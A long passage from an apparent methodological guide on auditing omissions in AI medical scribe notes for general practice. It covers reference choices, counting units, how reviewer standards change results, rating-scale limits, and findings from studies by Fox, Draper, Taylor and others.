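The last column follows from the other two. The transcript supported only about a quarter of the roughly 530 missing claims, but a single completeness score would have counted all of them as the model's omissions. Still, the model left out more than a third of the claims that the transcript supported, and the other two models left out about 50% and 55%.

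The split is approximate because all five judges were language models, and they were unanimous on only 381 of the 862 claims. Qwen3-235B's recall was higher, at 80.8%, on claims that all five agreed the transcript supported, so some of its apparent omissions may be claims that the transcript didn't clearly support.

The 55% figure should not be applied to general practice either, because a therapy session is mostly physical activity, while a telephone consultation with a GP is nearly all talk. A general practice could still use the method, and with a few dozen notes to check, a clinician could do the judges' work.

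Hossain and colleagues also tried to repair the drafts. They had a model build a knowledge graph from each transcript, in this case a list of its clinical concepts, each linked to the lines where it came up. Software compared the list with the draft, and a model then added whatever was missing. Recall of in-transcript claims rose by 4.6 to 9.7 percentage points, depending on the model, while recall of beyond-transcript claims rose by at most 2.1 points. We would expect this difference if the judges had sorted the claims roughly correctly.

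The repair recovered about one of the therapist's claims per note but added between 22 and 50 claims per note. A judge found support in the transcript for three quarters of the additions. The rest were either unsupported or had support that the judge missed, and the study cannot separate the two. Even if every addition were true, a GP would have far more to read before signing.

### Tracing a missing fact

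Start with the transcript, which is quick to search and shows whether the loss came before or after the summary.

1. **Search the transcript for the fact.** Try the patient's own words and likely misspellings, such as "wheezy" or "Brufen" for Mr Hall's reaction. If the transcript has the fact right, make sure it isn't elsewhere in the note, then generate the note again several times with the same template and with a different one. If the fact returns only with the different template, change the template. If it comes and goes with both, the model is inconsistent, and the GP will have to check for that kind of fact every time.
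2. **If the transcript lacks the fact or garbles it, listen to the recording.** Look for questions without answers and for words attached to the wrong speaker. If the fact is audible, the speech recognition lost it, so check the microphone, overlapping talk and how the software copes with that speaker. If there was an interpreter, check whether the patient said something that the interpreter left out.
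3. **If the fact is not in the recording, ask the GP how they knew it.** Something they saw or felt needs saying aloud or typing in. Something from the patient's record needs a scribe that can read the record, or a GP who adds it by hand.
4. **If the practice has neither the transcript nor the recording, re-enact the conversation.** Rabotin and colleagues had only the finished notes from their two scribes, so they could not tell whether the software had failed to transcribe the Spanish or had discarded it later. A colleague can play Mr Hall and mention the ibuprofen once, clearly, while the practice saves the transcript. If the fact reaches the new transcript but not the new note, the summary is the likelier culprit. If it reaches both, repeat the test with the GP talking over the remark.

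## Setting up an audit of omissions

To measure how often a scribe leaves things out, an auditor has to choose which consultations to test it on, what to compare its notes with, what to count, and who decides whether a missing fact matters. Careful auditors make these choices differently, so the same scribe can do well in one audit and badly in another. There is no accepted standard for making them. Kerimoğlu, Notermans and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Digital Scribes*, reviewed 16 studies published by February 2025 and found that none had used an established validation framework.

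### Which consultations to use

Live visits are the most realistic material for an audit. Real patients digress, bring relatives and mention the important thing as they leave. The GP can also say afterwards what they saw or decided. But a live visit happens only once, so it is hard to test several products on the same conversation. Outsiders can also rarely check the results. For example, *Objectify, Don't Delete* (2026), an evaluation of AI notes based on complaints about them, contains no notes, transcripts or verbatim complaints because they are all confidential patient data.

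Studies of live use are also scarce. Only four of the 16 studies that Kerimoğlu and colleagues reviewed tried a scribe in real visits, and they relied mainly on surveys and interviews. Five used data from real consultations without using the scribe during them, and seven used simulated or synthetic conversations.

With actors or recordings, every product gets the same consultation, and the auditor can plant a fact such as Mr Hall's ibuprofen reaction and see whether it reaches the note. But simulated consultations may be too easy. In their study of three commercial scribes, Fox and colleagues used recorded UK consultations between clinicians and actors, simulated US consultations, and two sets of scenarios they wrote themselves. At least one error survived their review in 43% of notes on the UK recordings and 28% of notes on the US consultations, but in only 18% and 14% of notes on the two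 written sets. The medical problems also differed, so tidier dialogue may not explain the whole gap, but an audit that uses only written scripts could easily make a scribe look more accurate than it is. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that real consultations are longer and messier than any of their material.

What an audit tests also depends on how the consultation is given to the scribe. Two of the three products processed replayed audio, while the third received the transcript directly and so could not introduce speech recognition errors. An auditor who pastes in a transcript is therefore testing only how the scribe summarises it.

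Recordings with actors seem better for comparing products before buying one, because any difference between the notes comes from the products or their settings. Live visits are better for checking a scribe that a practice already uses, since they include the practice's own patients, accents and rooms.

With live visits, the auditor has to save the draft before the GP edits it. In *AI-Assisted Clinical Documentation in Routine Danish General Practice* (2026), two outside doctors rated notes that the GPs had already reviewed, edited and approved. This is a fair test of what ends up in the record, but it doesn't show how much the scribe left out and the GP put back. The auditor should also record the date of each note. Fox and colleagues could not get a version number for any of the three products, so they can report only that the notes date from June and August 2026.

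### What to compare the notes with

The reference is the content that the audit treats as correct. Ten of the 16 studies in the review by Kerimoğlu and colleagues used clinician-written notes as the reference for AI notes. This is convenient, but it assumes that the clinician left nothing out.

#### Checking clinicians' reference notes

Fox and colleagues tested that assumption on two public collections of simulated consultations, PriMock57 from UK primary care and ACI-Bench from US outpatient clinics. Each consultation comes with a clinician-written note that researchers commonly use as the reference. They had a language model compare 98 of these notes with their transcripts and list every discrepancy, and instructed it not to penalise valid paraphrase. The model classed a discrepancy as material if it could affect the understanding or management of the patient.

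| | PriMock57 | ACI-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Notes checked | 53 | 45 |
| Notes with a material discrepancy | 53 (100%) | 45 (100%) |
| Mean material discrepancies per note | 10.7 | 7.1 |
| Material discrepancies that were missing facts | 310 of 566 (55%) | 185 of 320 (58%) |

The other discrepancies were errors, unsupported statements and uncertain statements recorded as certain. In one consultation the clinician told the patient "i think you've got a little contusion", and the note gave a definite diagnosis.

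The team puts more weight on the number of discrepancies per note than on the figure of 100%, because a single model did the checking against a strict standard. They also caution that the PriMock57 notes are deliberately terse, which inflates the count of missing facts, and that the checker is the same machinery they use to list the facts in a transcript. When they tested that machinery on consultations they had written themselves, it recovered 646 of the 650 facts that the human writers had listed. This suggests that it misses few facts, but it does not show that every fact it finds belongs in a note. After the team repaired the 98 notes, 17 still failed the strictest checks, another sign that the standard was demanding.

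These figures therefore do not measure how many serious mistakes GPs make in ordinary notes, but they are a good reason not to use such notes as an answer key. Even if only a quarter of the material discrepancies were real, the average reference note would contain about two or three.

Suppose an auditor compares the scribe's note on Mr Hall with the GP's own note, which leaves out the ibuprofen reaction. If the scribe leaves it out too, the auditor sees nothing wrong. If the scribe records it, the auditor may count it as a hallucination. The clinician's note can also contain things that nobody said aloud, as Hossain's team found in rehabilitation, and these look like omissions by the scribe.

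In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025) avoided the second problem. The team, which has ties to the scribe vendor Suki, asked specialists who had not met the patient to write "Gold notes" from the same recording and transcript that the software had. This makes the comparison fairer to the software, but the specialists can still forget things.

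Software that compares notes by their wording is also poor at detecting critical omissions. About half of the studies in the review by Kerimoğlu and colleagues used ROUGE, which scores how many words and phrases two texts share. Mr Hall's allergy line is about ten of the hundred words in his note, so leaving it out could lower the score less than harmlessly rewording the rest. The reviewers point to two studies, three years apart. The later one reported more usable and relevant notes but similar ROUGE scores. For a wider comparison of evaluation methods, Fox and colleagues cite *Measuring the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* by Dahlberg and colleagues (2026), a systematic review with an experimental benchmark.

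#### The transcript, or a list of facts

A transcript is a better reference for omissions if the scribe did not produce it. If the speech recognition software drops a patient's reaction to ibuprofen, it will be missing from both the scribe's transcript and its note, and an auditor comparing the two will find no omission. Someone has to check the transcript against the recording, at least where an answer is short or garbled.

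But a transcript is long, and two people reading it will notice different gaps. A list of key facts gives them the same questions to answer. Fox and colleagues used language models to build their lists, but a clinician could follow the same steps:

1. Work from the transcript alone, before anyone sees the AI note. Otherwise the note will influence what seems important.
2. Put one fact on each line, with the words from the transcript that establish it.
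3. Mark garbled or contradictory answers as uncertain.
4. Ask someone else to look for facts that the transcript doesn't support, trivia, and important facts that are missing from the list.

The last two steps are important because the team's first instructions to the model worked well on written scenarios but less well on real recordings, where a third of the lists (19 of 57) still had material faults after one round of correction. For example, the model had presented garbled speech as fact and included small talk. After the team corrected its instructions and inputs and deleted some disputed items, it had to discard only 4 of the 57 lists.

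People also miss things when they write lists. The model found 13 important facts missing from the human lists for 7 of the 30 scenarios the team wrote. Most were safety-netting advice and relevant negatives, which are among the facts most important for an audit of omissions to cover.

If actors play the consultation, the list has to come from the recording, not the script. The PriMock57 files include the complaint printed on the actor's cue card, which may differ from what the actor said. The printed complaint contributed to the rejection of five lists before the team removed it.

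A list still misses anything that nobody said aloud. For live visits, the GP can add those facts, and the auditor should mark them separately so that they aren't counted as omissions by a scribe that only had the audio.

### What to count

Suppose an auditor examines ten consultations of 100 sentences each. The notes omit 35 sentences that they should include, and these omissions occur in six of the ten notes. Two of the omissions are critical, and they occur in different notes. Suppose also that each missing sentence contains one key fact, that each consultation has 25 key facts, and that the notes contain 15 errors of other kinds.

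| Unit | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sentences missing | 35 of 1,000 | 3.5% |
| Share of key facts missing | 35 of 250 | 14% |
| Omissions as a share of all errors | 35 of 50 | 70% |
| Notes with an omission | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| Notes with a critical omission | 2 of 10 | 20% |

All five figures describe the same ten notes, so a vendor could truthfully advertise that its scribe misses only 3.5% of sentences even though most of its notes are incomplete.

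The share of sentences depends heavily on how much people chat. If each consultation had another 100 sentences about traffic and holidays, the figure would halve to 1.75% even though the notes were the same. Chat doesn't affect the share of key facts, but that share depends on the length of the list of facts.

Published audits often report omissions as a share of all errors, which is easy to misread. If an audit finds 35 omissions and 15 other errors, omissions make up 70% of the total. If the vendor then fixes ten of the other errors, that share rises to 88%, even though the scribe leaves out no more than before. The share helps a vendor decide what to fix next, but it doesn't measure how often a practice's notes will be incomplete.

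The share of notes with an omission is closer to what a GP wants to know, because a GP signs one note at a time. However, it counts a note with one omission the same as a note with ten, and long consultations give the scribe more chances to leave something out. For a practice, the most useful pair of measures is probably the share of notes with a critical omission and the share of key facts missing, each reported with its numerator and denominator.

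Auditors also need a rule for what counts as one omission. If the note leaves out all three symptoms that should send Mr Hall to A&E, they could count one missing piece of advice or three missing facts. In their study of three scribes, Fox and colleagues ended with 618 upheld findings, but the same error could turn up in several searches. When they grouped findings that a single correction would fix, about 265 distinct errors remained. Grouping by similar wording instead left between 352 and 529. They report their main result as a share of notes partly because duplicates cannot inflate it.

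When comparing audits, they also recommend never putting figures with different denominators side by side, and treating a type of error that nobody looked for as unmeasured rather than zero.

### Who reviews, and by what standard

Comparing the note with the reference gives the auditor a list of suspected omissions. Someone then has to decide which ones count, and this decision can change the result more than anything else in the audit.

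Fox and colleagues measured the effect directly. Language models had searched the notes from the three scribes for possible errors of every kind, and two other reviews by models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had then decided which to uphold. A third model settled disagreements. For the experiment, the team drew 115 of the 565 notes at random, in proportion to product and source. These notes had 1,295 suspected errors. Claude Opus 5 reviewed all of them again, with the same notes, transcripts and settings, but with a different instruction:

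- **Strict:** reject the suspected error if the note is at all defensible, and reject it when uncertain.
- **Lenient:** uphold it if a sensible colleague checking the note before sign-off would ask for a correction, including on small or debatable points.

If Mr Hall's note left out the advice to keep moving, a strict reviewer could argue that this is routine advice for back pain and not count the omission as an error, while a lenient reviewer would probably want the advice added.

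| Review standard | Suspected errors upheld | Notes flagged | Omissions as a share of upheld errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% | 33.9% |
| Both, strict, with a tiebreak | 10.3% | 27.8% | 23.9% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% | 28.2% |

Changing the instruction raised the number of upheld errors from 121 to 1,023, and no decision changed from upheld to rejected. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the same notes had at least one error.

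The results also depended on which model reviewed the notes. With the same strict instruction, GPT-5.5 flagged about twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5, and omissions made up a larger share of what it upheld. Adding the second model and the tiebreak to Claude Opus 5's strict review changed the proportion upheld by only one percentage point, so auditors who use a more elaborate panel still have to choose a standard.

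#### Why neither end is the true rate

These 1,295 suspected errors have no independent answer key. The strict reviewer had to reject anything it could defend, so it rejected some real errors. Two clinicians, one from outside the team, reviewed 13 suspected errors that the strict panel had rated important but rejected. They did not know which items the panel had rejected, and they judged all 13 to be genuine. This suggests that clinicians would count more errors than the strict panel did. But the two clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw across these checks, so they may have tended to agree with whatever they were shown.

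The lenient figure isn't accurate either, because it includes matters of documentation style that many GPs would leave alone and comes from a single pass by one model. GPT-5.5 applying a lenient standard might have upheld even more.

Both figures also depend on the search that came before the review. They leave out any error that no search found. The searching model discarded 7,780 of its own 13,678 suggestions as unimportant before any reviewer saw them, and nobody has checked the discarded ones.

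Strict review may reject a particularly large share of suspected omissions. In the full study, the panel upheld 24.6% of suspected fabrications but only 6.1% of suspected omissions. A reviewer can check a suspected fabrication by reading the transcript, but confirming an omission requires a judgement about what the note should have contained. In the sample of 40 rejected omissions mentioned earlier, another model pass attributed 26 rejections to this kind of judgement, 17 because the fact was not important enough and 9 because it was not necessary in that kind of note. The model classed three of the 40 as real omissions that the panel had wrongly rejected. The team's physician disagreed with the model about all three, but in most cases could read only part of the note.

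Fox and colleagues report that two vendors' research teams have found similar effects. Vachhani and colleagues flagged 35.2% of a set of notes, but only 9.1% of the same notes when they accepted reasonable clinical inference as supported. Bergman and colleagues reported errors in 24.4% of AI notes when an automated reviewer did the checking and in 6.2% when unaided clinicians did. Different standards may not fully explain the second gap, because the clinicians could also have overlooked errors.

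#### Choosing reviewers

The GP who saw the patient knows what they meant and what they agreed to leave out. But a GP who has forgotten a remark will not notice that it is missing. Taylor's team had physicians assess their own notes and thought the resulting count was probably an underestimate. An outside clinician with the recording and a list of facts can catch what the GP forgot. Ideally the outsider reviews first, and the GP then explains any apparent omissions. In some of the studies that Kerimoğlu and colleagues reviewed, medical students or researchers assessed the notes, and Kerimoğlu and colleagues doubt that such assessors always have the necessary judgement.

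It also helps to decide first whether the fact is absent from the note, and then whether it should have been there. Reviewers should mostly agree on the first question, while the second depends on the standard. Two reviewers can answer both questions independently, and a third can settle disagreements. The auditor should keep every individual answer, as Fox and colleagues did, to be able to recalculate the result later under a stricter or looser standard.

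A practice can then report a range, such as "12 of 40 notes lacked a fact that at least one reviewer wanted, and 4 lacked one that both considered critical". When a vendor quotes a single figure, a buyer should ask for the exact instruction the vendor's reviewers followed.

### What rating scales can show

Many studies ask raters to score the whole note instead of counting omissions, most often with the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9). *Assessing Electronic Note Quality Using the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9)* (Stetson et al., 2012) tested it on hospital admission notes, progress notes and discharge summaries. Raters score nine qualities, such as accuracy, organisation and succinctness, from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 45. Scribe studies often use a ten-item version that replaces "up-to-date" with items on hallucination and bias, for a maximum of 50.

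Only one item, "thorough", deals directly with omissions. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* (2024) describes an ideal note as one that "documents all of the issues of importance to the patient". The item can reveal a general weakness. In *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties* (2026), 82 respondents gave AI notes their lowest average score for thoroughness (3.4) and their highest for succinctness (3.9). HealthDay's *ACP: Lower quality scores seen for AI- versus human-generated visit notes* reports a comparison in which AI notes also trailed human ones most on thoroughness, by 1.23 points.

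But the score does not show which fact is missing, and one critical omission hardly changes the total. If a rater takes two points off "thorough" because Mr Hall's note omits the ibuprofen reaction, an otherwise perfect note still scores 48 out of 50. In the study with 82 respondents, the standard deviation of the total was 10.9 points, so a two-point drop would be indistinguishable from the ordinary differences between raters and notes. Palm's team quotes a description of the scale as "not designed to assess the presence or absence of specific note components".

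Raters also need something to compare the note with. The two outside doctors in the Danish study had no access to the scribe system or the patient's record, so they could judge whether a note was clear but had little way of knowing what it left out. In *AI-Assisted Medical Documentation in a Multilingual Swiss Health Care System* (2026), three language models rated thoroughness without an outside reference, so their scores reflected how plausible each note seemed, and a fluent note can seem plausible even if it fails to mention ibuprofen.

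#### How far raters agree

Two raters can judge the same note very differently. In a 2017 study by Walker and colleagues, cited by Fox and colleagues, pairs of raters scored 220 notes from an Australian emergency department, half of them by doctors working with human scribes. The correlation between the two raters' total scores was 0.07, where 1 would mean that the scores rose and fell exactly together and 0 that one rater's score was no help in predicting the other's. One note got 18 out of 45 from one rater and 41 from the other. The raters agreed on whether a note omitted any information for only 55% of the notes.

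Those raters had no training in the scale and spent two to four minutes on each note, so practice may improve agreement. In *Medical scribes: How do their notes stack up?*, an earlier study of human scribes in primary care, two doctors scored 20 notes separately, discussed their differences and reached more than 70% agreement. That figure is not directly comparable with 0.07 because it includes agreement by chance.

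In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls* (2026), seven junior doctors used eight items from the scale to rate AI summaries of 31 telephone calls about heart attack patients. Pairs of raters gave identical scores 62% of the time, but the average weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.19. Although the calls were between doctors and were not consultations, the result gives little reason to think that the scale has become reliable with AI text.

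Suki reaches a similar view in a white paper, *One score, nine dimensions, zero signal*, which reports that the company's raters could not agree on what counted as a hallucination and were unreliable even on accuracy. Suki sells a scribe and has an interest in how buyers measure scribes, but it is criticising a scale that its own staff used in the 2025 study by Palm and colleagues. Some studies cannot show disagreement because they had only one rater. In *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* (2024), one member of the research team gave all the PDQI-9 scores.

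#### More specific scales

Some instruments score particular parts of the note. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe on Medical Student Objective Structured Clinical Examination Notes* (2026) describes QNOTE as having 12 elements, including medications, adverse drug reactions and follow-up. Raters give each component 100 if it is fully acceptable, 50 if partially acceptable and 0 if unacceptable or missing. The US Veterans Affairs study of primary care notes added 18 items of its own to the PDQI-9, including the medication list and the reason for the visit. It also dropped the "useful" item because the definition was too ambiguous to apply.

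Zhou, Giorgi and colleagues (2025), in *From Feedback to Checklists*, turned users' comments on AI notes into yes/no questions. One comment was that a note "does not capture all the key clinical details discussed during the visit". Yes/no answers are easier to compare than scores from 1 to 5. However, the team's checklist covers one section of the note at a time and, according to Fox and colleagues, has no question about completeness across sections. An audit using it could therefore count a fact under the wrong heading as missing.

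These instruments would draw a rater's attention to an empty allergy section in Mr Hall's note. They would not help if the scribe had written "no known drug allergies" there, because the section would look complete to anyone who did not know about the ibuprofen. The rater would still need the list of facts from the consultation.

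## How often AI scribes leave things out

Researchers have tested AI scribes on acted consultations, on public recordings and in working clinics, and found omissions in all three. Their main figures range from 3.45% to 86.3%. Much of that difference arises because the lowest figure is a percentage of sentences and the highest is a percentage of errors.

### Seven products on eight acted consultations

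Draper and colleagues counted omissions per consultation. Between August 2024 and January 2025, seven AI scribes produced 56 notes on eight consultations. Actors took turns as doctor and patient, working from clinician-checked briefs, and the average consultation lasted just over seven minutes. Every scribe ran on its default settings with a standard four-part template (subjective, objective, assessment, plan). The researchers compared each note with a human-checked transcript and counted any clinical detail that came up in the conversation but not in the note as an omission.

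Omissions made up 83.8% of the errors, factual inaccuracies 8.3% and hallucinations 7.8%. The median number of omissions per consultation ranged from one to six depending on the product, so even the best product left something out of at least half of its eight notes.

More than half of the products left out psychosocial context (such as stress at work or a patient's fear of dementia or cancer), the effects of a medicine, or details of symptoms. Normal findings were also often left out. In Mr Hall's note, the scribe would be most likely to omit that his supervisor makes him lift alone, that his reflexes are normal, and that he answered "no" to some of the questions. Draper and colleagues advise clinicians to check particularly for missing psychosocial details and medications.

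The four doctors who rated severity thought most of the omissions mattered little. Only 5.3% had an average rating of 4 or more, compared with 18.8% of hallucinations and 17.6% of factual inaccuracies. Applying that 5.3% to the median number of omissions per note suggests that a serious omission would occur about once in 19 notes with the best product and once in three with the worst. These are rough estimates because they assume that the share was the same for every product and that the medians were close to the averages.

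A doctor also scored the same notes on the ten-item version of the PDQI-9. Five of the seven products had a median of at least 45.5 out of 50, so a product can score over 90% and still leave something out of half its notes.

The study covered only eight consultations, and Draper and colleagues think error rates may be slightly higher with real patients. The products have also had almost two years to improve, though omissions were again the most common error when the same group tested one product in 2025 for *AI-Generated Clinical Summaries*.

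### Six products in Canada

In a study published in July 2025, Ha and colleagues found omissions in all six products they tested. They recorded only whether each kind of error occurred at least once, so the study gives no omission rate. It is more useful for learning what the scribes left out.

The recordings were four sample consultations from the website of Canada's certification examination in family medicine. Four researchers rated the outputs separately and settled their differences by discussion. Family doctors then reviewed the ratings. Ontario's health ministry funded the wider project, which admitted only vendors that complied with the province's privacy law.

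The scribes most often left out details of the current illness, social history and lifestyle. Three left out relevant dietary information. The researchers were lenient about this because the information might already have been in the patient's chart. Another scribe consistently left out new social history that was directly relevant to the patient's complaint. This is worse because new information would not already be in the chart.

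Three products also lost detail by generalising. They recorded a "Colles fracture", a type of broken wrist, as a "fracture" and in one case as a "dog fracture", so a clinician could not tell from the note which bone was broken.

Ha and colleagues rated the notes on a three-point scale. Three products scored "excellent" despite their omissions, a label that meant they did well compared with the other products. The recordings were also publicly available, so vendors could have trained their software on them, which would make the scribes perform better in the test than on new conversations.

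### Three products on 142 consultations

The newest of these audits is Fox and colleagues' study of three commercial scribes, which they do not name. They work for Composo, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI but does not sell a scribe. They did not use Composo's products to measure the errors, but the company benefits if buyers worry about the quality of AI notes.

The 142 consultations were 57 UK primary care recordings, 45 simulated US outpatient visits and 40 scenarios that the team wrote. Scribe A received transcripts and wrote two notes per consultation, one with each of two templates. Scribes B and C received audio and each wrote one note per consultation. The three scribes produced 565 notes, most of them in August 2026.

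A language model then searched every note twelve times, once for each of eleven known kinds of error and once for anything else. The strict panel described in the previous section reviewed the 5,898 suspected errors that the model rated important enough to review, and upheld 618. Two clinicians checked 33 of the 618 between them and agreed that 32 were genuine.

Of the 565 notes, 177 (31.3%) still contained at least one error, and 15.4% had at least one omission. Allowing for chance, the omission rate could be between 12.0% and 19.0% for a similar mix of consultations. A GP should probably expect more errors than the overall rate, because 43% of notes from the UK recordings had at least one error.

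Errors appeared in 21% of notes from Scribe A, 40% from Scribe B and 42% from Scribe C. Fox and colleagues decline to rank the products on these figures. Scribe A never had to recognise speech, and the gap shrank greatly when they reviewed a sample of the errors more leniently.

Omissions made up 23.1% of the errors the strict panel upheld, behind wrong facts (33.5%) and additions (29.3%). They would have been the largest group if the panel had upheld suspected omissions as often as suspected fabrications, so the figure does not show that these scribes leave out less than the ones Draper and colleagues tested.

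None of the scribes had access to a patient record, and they often invented a name, a sex or a calendar date. Without those errors, the share of notes with any error falls from 31.3% to 24.8%. A scribe connected to the practice's records might avoid many of these errors, but the connection would do little to stop it leaving out a fact that the patient mentions for the first time, like Mr Hall's reaction to ibuprofen.

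#### What went missing

Fox and colleagues used software to group errors with similar descriptions, which produced 17 clusters. Four of them matter most for missing information.

| Cluster | Errors found | Consultations affected | Products affected | Graded critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies and medication | 111 | 33 | All three | 96 |
| Working diagnosis missing | 53 | 22 | Scribe A only | 52 |
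| Advice about work or sick notes missing | 16 | 8 | Scribes A and B | 6 |
| Urgent safety-netting weakened | 10 | 4 | All three | 10 |

The counts include repeats of the same error. The team estimates that the 111 allergy and medication errors represent about 47 distinct errors, and the 53 missing diagnoses about 32. The number of consultations affected better shows how widespread a problem is.

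Mr Hall's ibuprofen reaction would belong in the allergy and medication cluster. In one consultation in this cluster, the clinician asked about allergies and the patient answered, but the note recorded a new prescription and did not mention allergies. In another, the clinician told the patient to take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day. The note gave the dose as 500 mg up to four times a day, half the maximum the clinician had stated.

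Some errors in this cluster add false information to the note. One patient took ibuprofen for period pain, but the note instead listed nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. The next prescriber would not know about the ibuprofen and would think the patient had taken nifedipine. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, but the note recorded a definite allergy to aspirin. If the patient were having a heart attack, that entry could lead a clinician to withhold aspirin when it was needed.

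All the missing diagnoses came from Scribe A. In one case, the clinician told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, but the note contained the resulting advice and no diagnosis. The problem appeared with both of Scribe A's templates, so the cause is probably how the product formats notes in general. A practice can quickly check any scribe for this by reading a handful of notes and looking for the diagnosis the GP gave the patient.

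The notes left out advice about work in eight consultations. In one, the clinician told a patient who was a nurse to stay away from work, but the plan didn't mention it. The graders classed most of these errors as supporting because they rarely change treatment. But a GP deciding later whether to extend a sick note would have little information to base the decision on.

The safety-netting cluster is the smallest, but the graders rated every error in it critical. One clinician told a patient to make contact urgently if they had sudden weight gain, but the note listed this as a reason to book a routine appointment. Mr Hall's note would have the same fault if it listed new leg weakness as a reason to book a review, when the GP had told him to go to A&E that day. Fox and colleagues class this kind of error as a wrong fact because the symptom is still in the note, so an audit that counts only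 omissions could miss it.

The last two clusters contain too few consultations (eight and four) to estimate a rate, but they show that these failures happen. Changing products may not prevent them, because in 31 of the 142 consultations at least two of the three products made the same general type of error.

### Physicians checking their own draft notes

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor and colleagues) reports a pilot that, unlike the tests described so far, involved real patients. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, used the same AI scribe for 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of the drafts. Family doctors and general internists assessed 83% of these, so most of the visits were fairly close to general practice.

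For each draft, the physician answered four questions, one for each type of error. The question about omissions was whether the draft left out anything the physician would have included when writing the note without AI. If it did, the physician rated the potential for harm on a scale up to 5, which meant serious and imminent risk.

The physicians reported omissions in 64 drafts (18%), hallucinations in 41 (11.5%) and accidental inclusions in 33 (9.3%). They gave 45 of the 64 omissions a rating of 1 or 2, and 12 a rating of 3. The other seven, in 2% of all drafts, received a rating of 4 or 5.

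| Rating | Example of an omission |
|---|---|
| 1 | The patient's use of a supplement, and the discussion of its risks and benefits |
| 3 | A discussion of safety at home and a recommendation of assisted living |
| 4 | The patient's account of weight loss, fatigue and a change of medication |
| 5 | A CT scan that the clinician had discussed |

Taylor and colleagues also report that 94.7% of the drafts were free of significant errors, meaning errors of any of the four types that were rated 4 or 5. A draft that left out a recommendation of assisted living would therefore count as free of significant errors. The other drafts, about one in 19, contained an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it.

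The physicians probably undercounted omissions in particular, because they typically assessed a draft from memory about four hours after the visit. This may help explain why they reported more serious hallucinations (nine) than serious omissions (seven), while omissions made up 60% of the serious errors that Draper and colleagues found using a transcript.

The question also has physicians compare each draft with what they would normally write, so a doctor who writes three lines will find less missing than one who writes a page. The 31 physicians were volunteers, and most assessed fewer than the 20 drafts they had agreed to. With only seven serious omissions, the true rate could be anywhere between about 1% and 4%, allowing for chance alone.

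Taylor's 18% and the 15.4% from Fox and colleagues are comparable because both are shares of notes with at least one omission. The figures are close, but that is little evidence that either is right. Both are undercounts, because physicians forgot details in one study and a strict panel excluded some omissions in the other, so the similarity could be a coincidence.

### Omissions as a share of errors

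Other researchers report the proportion of errors that were omissions. As explained in the previous section, this does not measure how often notes are incomplete.

In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025), junior doctors read scripted consultations aloud to two commercial products and flagged the errors in the notes. Two reviewers then sorted the errors by type. According to the summary by Fox and colleagues, omissions made up 83% of the 66 errors from one product and 54% of the 61 from the other.

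The two products made almost the same total number of errors, but the percentages work out to about 55 omissions for the first and 33 for the second. The second product made more mistakes of other kinds, especially irrelevant or misplaced text, which accounted for a quarter of its errors. Because the same people judged both products, this is better evidence of a real difference between scribes than any comparison across studies.

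Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, tested five products on 14 simulated outpatient consultations. They played recordings from a laptop to each scribe on a mobile phone and graded the notes against a list of key elements for each case. Fox and colleagues report the results as errors in 26.3% of elements, with omissions making up 76.3% of errors. If both figures cover the same errors, about a fifth of the key elements were missing. That is a high rate for elements chosen for their importance, though the rate depends on how long and demanding the lists were.

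In a smaller study in 2025, also cited by Fox and colleagues, Arko and colleagues compared four commercial tools and found that 71% of errors were omissions.

#### Two earlier benchmarks

People still quote two older figures, neither of which describes a scribe that a practice could buy today.

The first, 86.3%, comes from the 2024 study in which Kernberg and colleagues gave ChatGPT-4 transcripts of consultations and asked it for structured notes. Two clinical experts checked each note against a list of the elements it should contain and found an average of 23.6 errors per case, about 20 of them omissions. Draper and colleagues found far fewer omissions in notes from commercial scribes, between one and six per consultation. But ChatGPT-4 is a general chatbot, and the two teams used different definitions of what a note should include, so the gap is not a reliable measure of how much scribes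 have improved.

The second figure, 3.45%, comes from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025). The team worked at Tortus AI, a London company that sells a scribe. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, fifty doctors annotated 12,999 sentences from notes written by language models, in experiments covering 18 configurations of the software. They found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences in the notes and omissions in 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts.

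In a consultation of 150 sentences, 3.45% would be about five missing sentences, which is compatible with the counts in other audits even though the percentage sounds much lower. The omission rate is a little over twice the hallucination rate, but the first is a percentage of sentences in the transcript and the second of sentences in the note. If a transcript has three times as many sentences as its note, there are about seven omissions for every hallucination.

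### What GPs report

Unlike most audits, user surveys cover real consultations in ordinary practices. But they are poor at measuring omissions, because GPs can report only the errors they noticed.

In the August 2025 survey by Blease and colleagues, 45 of the 141 GPs who used a scribe (32%) said they saw errors often or always. Separately, 44% said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation. About half (73) considered the errors insignificant or minor, and 20 (14%) considered them significant to critical.

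The GPs associated errors most often with consultations involving several patients or carers (38%), complex medical histories (35%) and patients whose first language was not English (31%). They mentioned speech impairments (21%) and noisy rooms (20%) less often. These percentages are shares of GPs, not error rates, so a GP who rarely sees patients with speech impairments would have little reason to mention them.

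The survey covered errors of every kind, and only a few free-text comments mention omissions specifically. One GP wrote that scribes "miss important bits". The respondents were a convenience sample, and 86% of them used the same product, Heidi. Only current users answered the questions about errors, so the results exclude GPs who had stopped using scribes because of their mistakes.

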